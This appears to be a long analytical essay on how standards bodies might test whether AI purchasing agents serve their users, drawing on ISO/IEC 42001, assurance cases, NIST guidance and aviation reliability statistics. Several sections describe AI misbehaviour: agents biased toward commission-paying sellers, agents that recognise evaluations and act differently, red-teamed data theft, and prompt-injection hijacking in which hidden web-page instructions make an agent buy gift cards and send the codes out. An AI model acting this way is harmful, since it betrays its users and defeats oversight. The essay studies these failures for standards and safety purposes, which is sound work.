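| Breach | Permission limits | Stop control | Log | Citation checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to spend €900 | Prevent it | Prevents it if the user reacts in time | Reveals it | Miss it |
| Keeps shopping after the user says stop | Limit the cost | Prevents it | Reveals it | Miss it |
| Invents a longer guarantee | Miss it | Misses it unless the user checks | Reveals it if it includes the seller's offer | Reveal it |
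| Chooses a worse offer for the commission | Miss it | Misses it unless the user suspects it | Reveals a pattern if it includes commissions and preferences | Miss it |

The table has no column for IEEE 7001 because the standard's effect depends on the level. A level 2 log for accident investigators would reveal much the same as the log in the table, while a manual would at most warn the user that the agent earns commissions.

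### Limits work whatever the agent's motives

Defenders of these substitutes can reply that users care about what happens to their money, not about an agent's motives. A €600 limit only needs the payment service to enforce it, whether the agent is loyal, disloyal or hacked. It holds even if a laboratory's trials don't resemble real purchases or the agent knows that someone is watching.

This reply is strong where a single failure could be expensive. A limit also makes a rough behavioural test more useful. If 1,000 trials without a failure put the failure rate below 0.3 per cent, and no failure can cost more than €600, the average loss is below 0.003 × €600 = €1.80 per purchase. Without the limit, the same test would not cap the loss. The calculation depends on the test's assumptions, but even if they are wrong, the user cannot lose more than €600 on one purchase.

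*Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* (Kotz) reports that two coalitions of cybersecurity and identity companies told NIST that organisations must be able to reconstruct events and assign responsibility when an agent fails. A good log also improves a user's chance of getting a refund, and a provider that expects an audit has a reason to remove bias before the auditor finds it.

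But permission limits depend on the systems that enforce them. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a vulnerability or find forgotten credentials that give it more access. Records can also be misleading. According to the trade publication Enterprise Security Tech, official guidance on agents warns that a compromised agent with excessive permissions could approve payments or change contracts while appearing legitimate in the audit log.

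The reply is also weakest for the breach that prompted the committee's clause, because a loss of €25 is far below any limit a user would set for a washing machine. Over a million purchases, users would lose €25 million, but no individual would lose enough to make a complaint worthwhile. Only the log offers much protection here, and only if it includes the commissions and somebody analyses it.

The committee could look for a substitute closer to the problem. It probably could not ban commissions, because ISO/IEC keep commercial terms out of standards. But it could require that the part of the agent that ranks offers receive no information about commissions, and a tester could verify this by inspecting the inputs. The provider could still train the agent to prefer certain sellers by name. If the committee also required the provider to hide sellers' names from the agent, the agent could not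 avoid a seller known for delivering late.

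## Requirements on the organisation, and arguments in place of tests

A committee that cannot test a finished product can sometimes regulate how the manufacturer makes it. The performance principle, in clause 5.4 of the ISO/IEC drafting rules, favours tests on the final product but allows exceptions for processes such as hot rolling and extrusion. Under the same clause, pressure vessels may require inspection of the manufacturing process.

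Filling a finished boiler with water and raising the pressure shows that it holds today, but this test may miss a small flaw inside a weld that will grow into a crack over ten years. An inspector who watches the welding and checks the materials can prevent many such flaws, because engineers know which welding methods produce sound welds. A committee that regulated how providers develop purchasing agents would likewise need to know which development methods produce loyal agents.

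### When testing takes a million years

Civil aviation faced this problem with software. A common target for critical equipment on airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993).

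In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test for such a target. If a system may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Engineers running n copies at once should expect to wait 10¹⁰/n hours for the first failure, which is about 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. One failure would still be too few for a reliable estimate.

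Littlewood and Strigini started from a test without failures and asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from it. If the software has run for t₀ hours without failing, they put the probability that it survives another t hours at

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After running for 1,000 hours without failure, the software has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only about one chance in a million of surviving another 10⁹. An observer would need to watch it run for 10⁹ hours without failure before it had an even chance of surviving another 10⁹.

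Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether a developer's good record could make up for missing test evidence. Suppose a company has used the same method on n projects and all n succeeded. Without other information, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance of failure. They consider even this optimistic, because a new product always differs somewhat from the earlier ones.

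A purchasing agent is easier to test in one respect, because each agent makes few purchases. Butler and Finelli noted that engineers can test a system much faster if it rarely has to act in real use. In their example, a system that receives one input a month, but can process it in a tenth of a second in the laboratory, would take 16 days to test instead of a million years.

But faster testing leaves other doubts. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and observed that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence was now limited by whether engineers could trust the simulation and the program that decides which results are correct. In tests of an AI system's loyalty, these are the hard questions however fast the tests run.

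### Practices graded by severity

Aviation had chosen a different approach before 1993. DO-178, its guidance document on airborne software, first appeared in 1982. For the 1985 revision, the drafters considered numerical limits on software errors but concluded that the available methods did not give trustworthy enough results, so they relied on good development practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini's unkind summary of this position was that a very low failure probability is necessary, nobody can prove that it has been achieved, and so regulators will accept some other, insufficient method.

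Since 1992, DO-178 has graded software from level A to level E by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft, according to *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018). Level E software has no objectives to meet. The most critical software has 71 under the current version, DO-178C, according to *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015). One group of objectives covers the step from system requirements to software requirements. Reviewers check that the software requirements are complete and add nothing extraneous.

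IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety equipment, has four "safety integrity levels", or SILs. Each has a target for dangerous failures and a list of recommended techniques, such as module testing, static analysis and formal proof. At SIL 4, the strictest level, equipment that works continuously should fail dangerously less than once in 10⁸ hours. The standard also highly recommends statistical testing at this level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard itself says such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

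Critics object to attaching a number to the claim that more careful development produces fewer failures, though the claim itself seems reasonable. Bishop (2005) argues in *SILs and Software* that there is "no technical basis" for linking the recommended techniques to the failure rates. One reason is that the number of faults depends on the size of the program. If good commercial practice leaves three faults per thousand lines of code, it leaves three in a program of a thousand lines and 3,000 in a program of a million.

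Bishop checked his argument on a real system of 200,000 lines of code whose developers had followed the practices for SIL 1, the least strict level. He estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained, and that in the worst case these would cause a dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. The target for SIL 1 is at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. The system then ran for 3,000 hours without one, so his estimate was cautious, but 3,000 hours is far too short to confirm the target. The operators could accept the system because other safeguards limited the harm.

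In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that engineers who used IEC 61508 still did not agree on what they could claim about a system built with the practices for a given safety integrity level (SIL). They also complained that after twenty years of using these practices, companies had collected little hard evidence on whether they worked.

### What the record shows

Defenders can cite Rushby, who wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software, though some had come from faulty requirements that the software carried out correctly. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 fit the second description. The flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, much as its designers had specified.

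In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, Short tried to check the SIL 4 target against decades of experience with railway signalling. He added up about 7.1 × 10⁸ hours of operation and knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of this equipment. To avoid concluding that accidents were impossible, he assumed one had happened, which gives a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

But the target concerns unsafe failures, and most of these do not cause an accident. In Britain, trains had dangerously passed a red signal roughly 500 times for every accident that resulted. Short assumed a similar ratio for signalling equipment, between 100 and 1,000 to one, and arrived at 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, which is at least ten times worse than the target. He thinks the true rate is lower, because he could not find figures for much of the equipment in service. When he guessed at the missing figures,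 the rate fell to about 10⁻⁸, at the edge of the SIL 4 band. Thirty years of good experience had therefore not yet confirmed that the equipment met the target, although they are strong evidence that it rarely kills anyone.

This record gives only modest support to a process standard for loyal agents. The signalling engineers knew what an unsafe failure was, and they would have learned from an accident that they had missed one. Aviation engineers compare code with written requirements, but a purchasing agent learns much of its behaviour from training data, and nobody has managed to write down its most important requirement precisely.

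British nuclear regulators took a more cautious approach to the same uncertainty. Under guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini describe, designers could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, and had to use other protection to make the plant safe enough. A spending limit on a purchasing agent applies the same idea.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of a company

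ISO/IEC 42001, the main ISO and IEC process standard for AI, sets requirements for the organisation more than for the engineering. It is a management system standard, published in December 2023, with the same clause structure as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply it.

Under ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the company must first determine the purpose of its AI systems, its own role, who has an interest in the systems, and what those parties require. It also decides which of these requirements its management system will address and which of its activities the management system will cover.

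Top management then adopts an AI policy, which must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. Management also assigns responsibilities and provides resources. The company sets criteria for distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable risks, assesses its risks against those criteria and decides how to treat each risk. In a separate impact assessment, it considers the consequences for individuals, groups and societies.

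The company treats the risks by selecting controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). A comparison by the AI Verify Foundation (2024) includes controls for assessing the system's impact on individuals and for verifying and validating the system, and a similar comparison by NIST includes controls on suppliers and responsible use. The company does not have to use all 38. It records which controls it needs, and why it included or excluded them, in a "statement of applicability". ISO/IEC note that controls may not always have the intended effect.

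Once the system is running, the company monitors it, audits it internally and reports the results to management. If the company finds it has not met a requirement, it must correct the problem and deal with the cause so that the problem does not recur.

### The auditor visits the agent's maker

ISO/IEC 42001 defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory", which is much looser than the definition in the drafting rules. Under this definition, an auditor visiting the maker of the purchasing agent could argue that users generally expect a shopping agent to be loyal to them, and ask how the company has taken this into account.

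| Question | Records that would probably satisfy her | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Whose expectations did you consider? | A list of interested parties and of the expectations the company chose to address | Whether the company should have left any out |
| Could commissions bias the agent? | A risk assessment that names the problem and rates it against the company's criteria | Whether users would accept those criteria |
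| Whom would this harm, and how much? | An impact assessment with the affected groups and the planned remedies | Whether the estimate is right |
| Did you test for it? | A test plan, results and a signed approval | Whether the test can detect disloyalty |
| What do you know about the underlying model? | An evaluation of the supplier | What the model learned in training |
| What do you do about failures? | Complaints, internal audits and corrective actions | Failures that users never notice |

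*ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, a guide from the software vendor SureCloud, lists examples of the evidence that companies prepare for the impact assessment: a documented process, records that name the affected groups and the remedies, and a list of events that trigger a new assessment. According to SureCloud, a common gap is that companies do the assessment once, at the design stage, and never revisit it. A vendor has a reason to make compliance look demanding, but this gap would matter for an agent whose underlying model changes every few months.

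Suppose the maker does all of this conscientiously. It identifies commission bias as a risk and decides that an average loss to users of up to €10 per purchase is acceptable. In its tests, the agent picks a worse offer because of the commission in 20 per cent of purchases, which costs the user €25 each time. The average loss is 0.2 × €25 = €5 per purchase, well within the limit. Management accepts the risk, the internal auditor confirms that everyone followed the procedure, and few users complain because few notice. If the company earns €26 each time the agent picks a worse offer for the commission, it makes an average of €5.20 per purchase from the bias.

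A company could conform to ISO/IEC 42001 and still ship a disloyal agent, either knowingly or because an overly easy test missed the disloyalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a certificate against the standard does not attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

The process still has some value. Without it, the first company might never have measured the 20 per cent. A regulator or a court could later ask why management accepted that figure, and an auditor may embarrass a company into setting a better limit. But whether the standard makes agents more loyal depends on how companies use the freedom it gives them.

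For AI that controls physical equipment, *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes keeping the conformity decision as it is and adding a separate diagnosis of the technical system. The auditor starts from an obligation in the standard and the evidence for it, then records what that evidence shows about the system's architecture and security. For the purchasing agent, a similar diagnosis could read "test completed, but the agent saw no commissions". The company would still conform, and readers would know that nobody had tested for the bias.

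### From values to design requirements: IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000, published in 2021, gives engineers a procedure for dealing with ethical concerns while they design a system. The team describes how people will use the system, asks the people it affects what they value, and ranks those values. The team then turns these into "ethical value requirements" and derives system requirements from them. It records the value behind each requirement, so an auditor can trace the requirement back to a concern that somebody raised.

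The maker of the purchasing agent might hear from users that they want an agent on their side. The team could record this value as loyalty and write the requirement that commissions must not influence the ranking of offers. This requirement might lead to a design in which the ranking component receives no information about commissions, and to a test that switches the commission between two sellers.

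An auditor can check each link in this chain, and the last two items are close to the substitutes that a standards committee might choose. But she cannot tell from the links whether they preserve the meaning of the original value. "On my side" could also have meant that the agent should refuse to buy the leaky machine or should bargain harder. If the team dropped these ideas early and recorded its reasons, the traceability would be perfect, but the agent could still disappoint the users who raised them. IEEE 7000 is most useful for showing where the team narrowed the value's meaning.

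### Claim, argument and evidence

An assurance case adds an explicit explanation of why the evidence should be convincing. In Rushby's description, a claim states the property, evidence provides facts about the system's design, development and testing, and an argument connects the two through smaller claims. Holloway and Graydon also list the context and the assumptions. Engineers usually call an assurance case for safety a safety case.

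Under a standard such as DO-178C, a company produces the evidence the standard lists, but the committee's reasons for requiring that evidence are mostly unwritten. Holloway and Graydon, in work for the aviation regulator, tried to reconstruct those reasons. They wrote out an argument for each software level but had difficulty discerning the justifications for individual steps. They also found that the argument relies fundamentally on a separate safety process and on the system requirements being right.

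Assurance arguments are rarely proofs. Rushby calls their steps "inductive", meaning that the evidence strongly supports a claim without guaranteeing it. Suppose an engineer argues that a component is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in between. This argument also depends on the assumption that the aircraft has no other modes of operation. A good assurance case states such assumptions and any remaining doubts so that readers can examine them.

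ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 shows how a committee can write requirements for an assurance case. It sets out the structure and contents of a case for any property, requiring a claim, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions, and leaves the notation to the user. The first edition, from 2011, expressly set no requirements for the quality of the contents. An auditor can verify that every claim has an argument, so the requirement fits the drafting rules, but a company could conform with a weak argument.

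UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, first published in 2020, goes further into the subject matter. The developer must produce a safety case and have somebody independent assess it. The standard has long lists of hazards and mistakes that the developer must consider, such as unusual road users or gaps in the training data. The developer must also define indicators that show whether the claims in the case still hold once the cars are on the road. UL 4600 leaves the developer to propose and defend a pass mark for how safely a car must drive.

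### A case for the purchasing agent

The committee could require each provider to publish an assurance case for loyalty. "Acts in its principal's interest" would be too vague as the top claim, so a provider might instead claim that in fewer than 1 per cent of the home appliance purchases its agent makes for account holders, another available offer ranked higher under the account holder's recorded preferences. The provider could support this claim with five smaller ones.

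| Claim | Possible evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded preferences reflect what users want | Interviews after delivery | Users may not know what they missed |
| The agent fails fewer than 1 per cent of trials | 1,000 trials without a failure | Scoring errors |
| The trials resemble real purchases | Tasks sampled from recent logs | New products and sales tactics |
| The agent behaves the same in use as in trials (**weakest step**) | Comparison of trials with live purchases | The agent may recognise the trials |
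| The provider will notice if this changes | Monitoring, and new trials after each update | Slow or hidden changes |

The second claim is one of the easiest to support, since 1,000 trials without a failure already limit the failure rate to about 0.3 per cent. It also looks the most scientific, and a provider would probably give it the most space. The fourth claim is the weakest because more trials of the same kind would not strengthen it. An agent that recognises the trials could pass a million of them.

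The provider could strengthen that step by experimenting on live purchases, where the agent has no artificial scenario to recognise. For example, it could randomly decide for each purchase whether the agent sees the sellers' commissions. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 purchases with this information and 10,000 without it, and buys from commission-paying sellers in about half of them. Chance alone would produce a difference of around 0.7 percentage points between the groups, so a difference of 2 points would be good evidence of bias. But the experiment would miss a preference for certain sellers acquired in training, since that would affect both groups equally.

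The top claim can fail if any of the five claims is false. Suppose a reader is 95 per cent confident in each, and her doubts are independent. Her confidence that all five are true is then 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. If she is only 60 per cent confident in the fourth claim, it falls to 0.95⁴ × 0.6, or about 49 per cent. These percentages are judgements, not measurements. Rushby notes that experts have no generally agreed method for assessing inductive arguments, though he is fairly optimistic about probabilistic methods. Even with rough figures, the provider could see that another 10,000 laboratory trials would be a poor use of its money.

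### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

The company that writes an assurance case usually wants to sell the product, and it knows from the start that the case must conclude the product is acceptable. Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher at MIT, has argued that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already believe. An engineer who has to show that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is safe, rather than for the hazards they would look for if they had to find out how it could kill somebody.

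The best-known example supporting this objection is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in September 2006. It caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier.

The Nimrod Review of 2009, led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. The review also criticised QinetiQ, the company that was supposed to provide independent advice. Appointing an independent reviewer is therefore not enough if the reviewer shares the assumption or does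 not read the documents closely.

The maker of a popular purchasing agent could easily make the same mistake by assuming that the agent must be loyal because millions of users are happy, and that the only remaining job is to document this. User satisfaction doesn't show that the agent is loyal, because the happy users include everyone who lost €25 without noticing.

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep safety cases but make them shorter and clearer, and have them written by people who knew the aircraft. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that writers would start from what could go wrong. Rushby also accepts the danger, and treats countering confirmation bias as one of the two main problems in evaluating a case.

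Supporters of assurance cases can also reply that a checklist does not remove the bias. A company that wants its product approved can fill in a risk assessment for ISO/IEC 42001 just as complacently, and outsiders would have less to criticise because the company never had to explain why its evidence was enough. I would not take this as a defence of private assurance cases, because outsiders need to read an argument to criticise it.

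### Safety cases for AI alignment

AI researchers have started to sketch such arguments for advanced models. Two sketches from 2025, both with contributors from the UK AI Security Institute, work around the missing test in different ways.

*A sketch of an AI control safety case*, by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, considers an agent that works inside an AI company and might try to smuggle out confidential data. The safety argument does not assume that the agent is loyal. A red team builds versions of the agent that attempt the theft, and the company measures how often its safeguards stop them. The argument then depends on three claims: that the red team made the agent try as hard and as skilfully as it could, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use, and that the company has extrapolated cautiously from the test to deployment. For the purchasing agent, a provider could train a version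 to favour commission-paying sellers and check whether its monitoring catches it. The provider would not need to establish what the normal agent is inclined to do, but a €25 bias is much harder to spot than stolen data.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues, argues for the model's honesty itself. The developer trains an agent through debates in which AI systems challenge each other's answers before a judge. The top claim depends on four others:

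- the agent has become good at the debate game
- being good at the game means that it is mostly honest
- it will not become much less honest in use
- the setting can tolerate some errors.

A developer can measure the first claim fairly directly. The second depends on theory and experiments that do not yet exist, and Buhl and colleagues present it as a set of open research problems. The third is hard to test because a model may recognise that it is being evaluated. The fourth suits a purchasing agent well, since a user can return a mistaken purchase such as a washing machine.

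## Recording what was not measured: NIST's voluntary guidance

ISO and IEC insist on verifiable requirements because somebody will later claim to meet them. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework sets no pass marks, and NIST issues no certificates against it. NIST can therefore name a property that nobody knows how to test, with no risk of issuing a certificate that overstates what was verified.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) gives an example of a system requirement that is much like the purchasing-agent committee's clause: "the system shall respect the privacy of its users". An ISO editor would object that this gives no criteria for respect. The vagueness does less harm here because NIST only wants companies to elicit such requirements from the people involved with a system, and wants those people to understand them.

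### Govern, map, measure and manage

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. For the purchasing agent, "govern" would mean that senior managers decide who answers for the agent and how much risk the company will bear. Under "map", staff would write down what the agent is for, who uses it and what could go wrong, which should include commission bias. Under "measure", they would assess these risks before release and regularly afterwards. Under "manage", they would decide which risks to treat and whether to release the agent.

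Each function has a list of outcomes describing what a well-run organisation will have achieved. NIST stresses that they are not a checklist, and a company may select only some of them. *Framing Risk* (2023) adds that NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. The company that accepted an average loss to its users of €5 per purchase could do the same under this framework.

### The entry for what nobody measured

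MEASURE 1.1 is the most relevant outcome here. Under it, a company chooses metrics for the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant, and documents the risks and characteristics "that will not – or cannot – be measured". NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the playbook that accompanies the framework, suggests that companies justify each omission and list the metrics they considered but did not use.

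Two companies could follow this advice very differently. Both of these entries are invented:

| | Empty entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Alignment | Whether commissions change which offer the agent buys |
| Reason for not measuring | No accepted metric | The test shop shows the agent no commissions |
| Metrics considered | None listed | Switching the commission between two sellers, postponed for lack of staff |
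| Possible harm | Low | About €25 per affected purchase, number of purchases unknown |
| Meanwhile | Will monitor | Log all commissions, review 400 close choices by June |

The empty entry is true in a sense, since no accepted metric for alignment exists, but a reader learns nothing about the agent from it. The word "low" has no basis. NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is either high or low.

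A buyer can see from the useful entry that the company could have run a simple test and chose not to. NIST puts "will not" and "cannot" in the same sentence. A company has an obvious reason to write "cannot" when it means "will not", but the list of rejected metrics makes this harder to hide.

MEASURE 1.1 has a larger gap, because it covers only the risks that the company has mapped. If nobody at the company thinks of commissions, or nobody wants to, the risk is left off the list and the company does not have to explain why. NIST also does not specify who gets to read the entry, so a company could write an excellent one and show it to no one.

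In a separate outcome, MEASURE 3.2, NIST asks companies to consider ways to track risks that have no metrics. The agent's maker could count refunds, or compare purchases from sellers that pay commission with purchases from those that don't. A sudden change in either figure would be a reason to investigate, though neither would be a conformance test.

The framework is under revision. According to a note now on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These changes do not affect MEASURE 1.1. NIST does not appear to have published the revised version yet, so the 2023 wording still stands.

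### Zero drafts

NIST also wants to speed up the writing of standards that companies *can* claim to meet. Since March 2025 it has been preparing "zero drafts", complete proposals that it hands to a standards body for the usual votes and revisions. NIST chose two subjects for the pilot, AI testing and the documentation of models and datasets. It looks for subjects with "a science-backed body of work", so a zero draft on loyalty is unlikely for now.

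NIST released an outline of its planned document on testing in July 2025. It described the document as an overarching framework to be used with ISO and IEC's testing standards. The document will help organisations decide how to approach testing but will not focus on specific methods. A year later, NIST's project page still listed only the outline.

NIST published a related draft in August 2026, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which describes a four-stage method for building a customised assessment out of "events", as in a decathlon. ("TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The method covers agents, but each organisation starts from its own objectives, so a provider that mainly wants fewer complaints could build a thorough assessment that leaves out commissions.

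The documentation draft is much further along. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides a template with eight main fields for a model, including its intended use, training and evaluation. Only the field that identifies the model is required. A stricter default version adds some requirements and recommends the evaluation field, but a document can leave recommended fields empty and still conform.

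Even in the stricter version, information on how stable and reproducible the test results are, including confidence intervals, is optional. The field for performance limitations is recommended only if an evaluation has found some, so a provider that never tested for commission bias would have nothing to report there. The evaluation part has no separate field for unmeasured properties, although Amironesei and Dunietz advise providers to communicate the limitations of their tests.

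The draft also covers only the model itself, meaning its architecture and parameters. Bias that came from the provider's instructions to the agent, or from separate software that ranks the offers, would fall outside its scope. Amironesei and Dunietz say they left whole AI systems to future work because practices for documenting them are less mature. That reason is fair and easy to find in the draft.

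The most promising part for the committee is the profile, which anyone may write to add fields to the template or make optional fields mandatory. The committee could write a profile for the models behind purchasing agents, with a mandatory evaluation field and a new mandatory field for properties that were not measured. A provider that left the new field blank could not claim to conform to that profile.

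All this depends on what happens after NIST hands over the draft. NIST plans to submit the final text to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes the project and SC 42 accepts it, other countries can change any part of the text, and NIST expects to be "just one voice among many".

### Whether a benchmark measures what its name promises

Suppose a provider reports that its agent scored 98 per cent on a benchmark called "Shopping Loyalty", in which each task is to find the cheapest machine within a budget. The score would measure search and arithmetic. An agent that favoured sellers paying commission could still do very well, because no task includes a commission. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, meaning that the test does not measure the concept it is supposed to measure.

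The framework already includes "construct validation" among the matters that companies should document. NIST gave more detail in January 2026 in a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft first covers defining the objective and selecting a benchmark, then running the evaluation, then analysing and reporting the results. This order helps with validity because an evaluator who first writes down "find out whether commissions change the agent's choice" will probably notice that the benchmark has no commissions in it.

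NIST writes that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", and that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective. In its request for comments, it asked when other kinds of evaluation would be more useful. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed the agency to research on the reliability of agents, which matters to a user who cares how an agent handles each purchase, not just how it performs on average.

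NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, left agent evaluations out of its guide to good practice and referred readers to the AI 800-2 draft, among other sources. It also left out how to build a new evaluation and how to interpret the results, and anyone writing a test of loyalty would need help with both.

A companion report, AI 800-3, concerns uncertainty. NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from "generalized accuracy", which is how well a model would do on the wider population of similar questions. The difference can be large. Suppose a laboratory gives the purchasing agent 100 shopping tasks and repeats each one ten times. The agent fails ten of the tasks every time and never fails the others, so its failure rate is 10 per cent. If the laboratory treats the 1,000 runs as independent, it will calculate a standard error of

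√(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) ≈ 0.9 percentage points.

But the repeats added no information, because the agent always did the same thing on the same task. The laboratory really has a sample of 100 tasks, and the standard error is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 3 percentage points.

The plausible range for other similar tasks is therefore about 4 to 16 per cent, not 8 to 12. The same mistake would make a record with no failures look stronger than it is. After a thousand runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3 per cent if the runs are independent, but it could be as high as 3 per cent if they are 100 tasks repeated ten times each.

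Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. NIST uses statistical models to estimate how much of the variation comes from question difficulty, and has tried them on 22 leading language models and three common benchmarks. Such methods would better show how much chance affects the purchasing test's results, but they would not fix the "Shopping Loyalty" benchmark.

NIST is also working on the problem of agents that have seen the test before. According to Defense One (2026), it has started a voluntary testing programme in which developers run their models on data that NIST has kept hidden. The first tasks involve image analysis.

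### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

The AI Agent Standards Initiative of February 2026 has three strands: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. NIST wants agents that can "function securely on behalf of" their users. That goal involves both security and acting for a principal, but most of the work that followed has been about security.

NIST had already requested information on agent security in January. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists the topics as threats and vulnerabilities, human oversight, secure development, and monitoring. In the request, NIST did mention models that pursue misaligned objectives without any attacker, but as one more source of security risk. The concept paper on agent identity came next, and NIST then planned listening sessions for April on barriers to using AI in finance, health care and education.

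It is not always clear which later documents belong to the initiative. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy that classifies attacks on agents partly by the attacker's goals and knowledge. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 18 December. Two weeks after its release, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on measuring uplift, or how much AI increases what people can do. None of these documents appears to offer a test of whose interest an agent serves.

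### Turning an agent against its user

NIST's work on agent hijacking is the closest it has come to testing part of the committee's clause. A purchasing agent has to read sellers' web pages, and an attacker could hide instructions in one of them to buy gift cards and send the codes to a stranger. If the agent follows those instructions, it has been hijacked.

In January 2025, NIST's AI centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, described tests of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces and services in which an agent handles tasks such as email and bank transfers. Each trial combined an ordinary task from the user with a malicious instruction planted in the data the agent had to read. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out the planted instruction.

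The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded in 11 per cent of trials. Red teamers from the American and British institutes then developed new attacks aimed at this model, and the best succeeded in 81 per cent. The agent had not changed, so a certificate based on the first figure would have been badly misleading within weeks.

Allowing attackers 25 attempts at each attack also raised their average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attempt had had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, the rate would have been nearly 100 per cent. The agent must therefore have resisted some malicious tasks quite consistently while remaining vulnerable to others, which the average does not show.

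Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now a very old model, but NIST's centre later took part in a much larger public competition, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and also conceal it from the user. Most attempts failed, but participants found at least one successful attack against every model.

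Hijacking is easier to test than loyalty because the tester does not have to decide what is in the user's interest. Almost no user wants gift card codes sent to a stranger, so the tester only needs to check whether the agent sent them. A committee could turn this into a conformance test by specifying the attacks and a maximum success rate, although the jump from 11 to 81 per cent suggests it would have to update the attacks often.

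But an agent can resist attacks without being loyal to its user, because a seller that pays commission with the provider's agreement is not an attacker. Better resistance to hijacking might even make this kind of disloyalty more consistent. Developers often defend agents by training them to put the provider's instructions ahead of text on web pages. An agent trained this way will also more reliably follow a provider's instruction to prefer sellers that pay commission.

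### Misbehaviour without an attacker

NIST has begun to deal with agents that go wrong without being attacked, though mainly in its work on incidents. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, which covered harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, went further in October and defined a "control incident".

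In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The agencies exclude actions that result from hijacking. They count breaches of implicit policies as well as written ones, and give unauthorised financial transactions as an example. Mythos 5's attempt to plant malicious code in a stranger's software project would probably count.

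This definition covers misbehaviour by the agent itself, so it is closer to a behavioural alignment requirement than anything in the hijacking tests. But it protects the operator's rules. If a company runs the purchasing agent for its customers, the company is the operator and the customer is the principal. An agent that spends €900 against a €600 limit breaks a rule the operator enforces, while one that buys the €520 machine breaks no such rule and earns the operator €26.

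Neither line of work therefore covers the commission. NIST's hijacking tests don't apply because there is no attacker, and the commission doesn't meet the definition of a control incident because the operator has no objection.

### Nobody has to write the entry

NIST's approach has an advantage over a vague mandatory requirement. A company that properly follows MEASURE 1.1 tells its own managers, and perhaps its customers, that nobody has tested the agent's loyalty, whereas certification against an untested clause would suggest that someone had, even though the evidence is the same. The written records would also give researchers a list of the measurements that companies need most.

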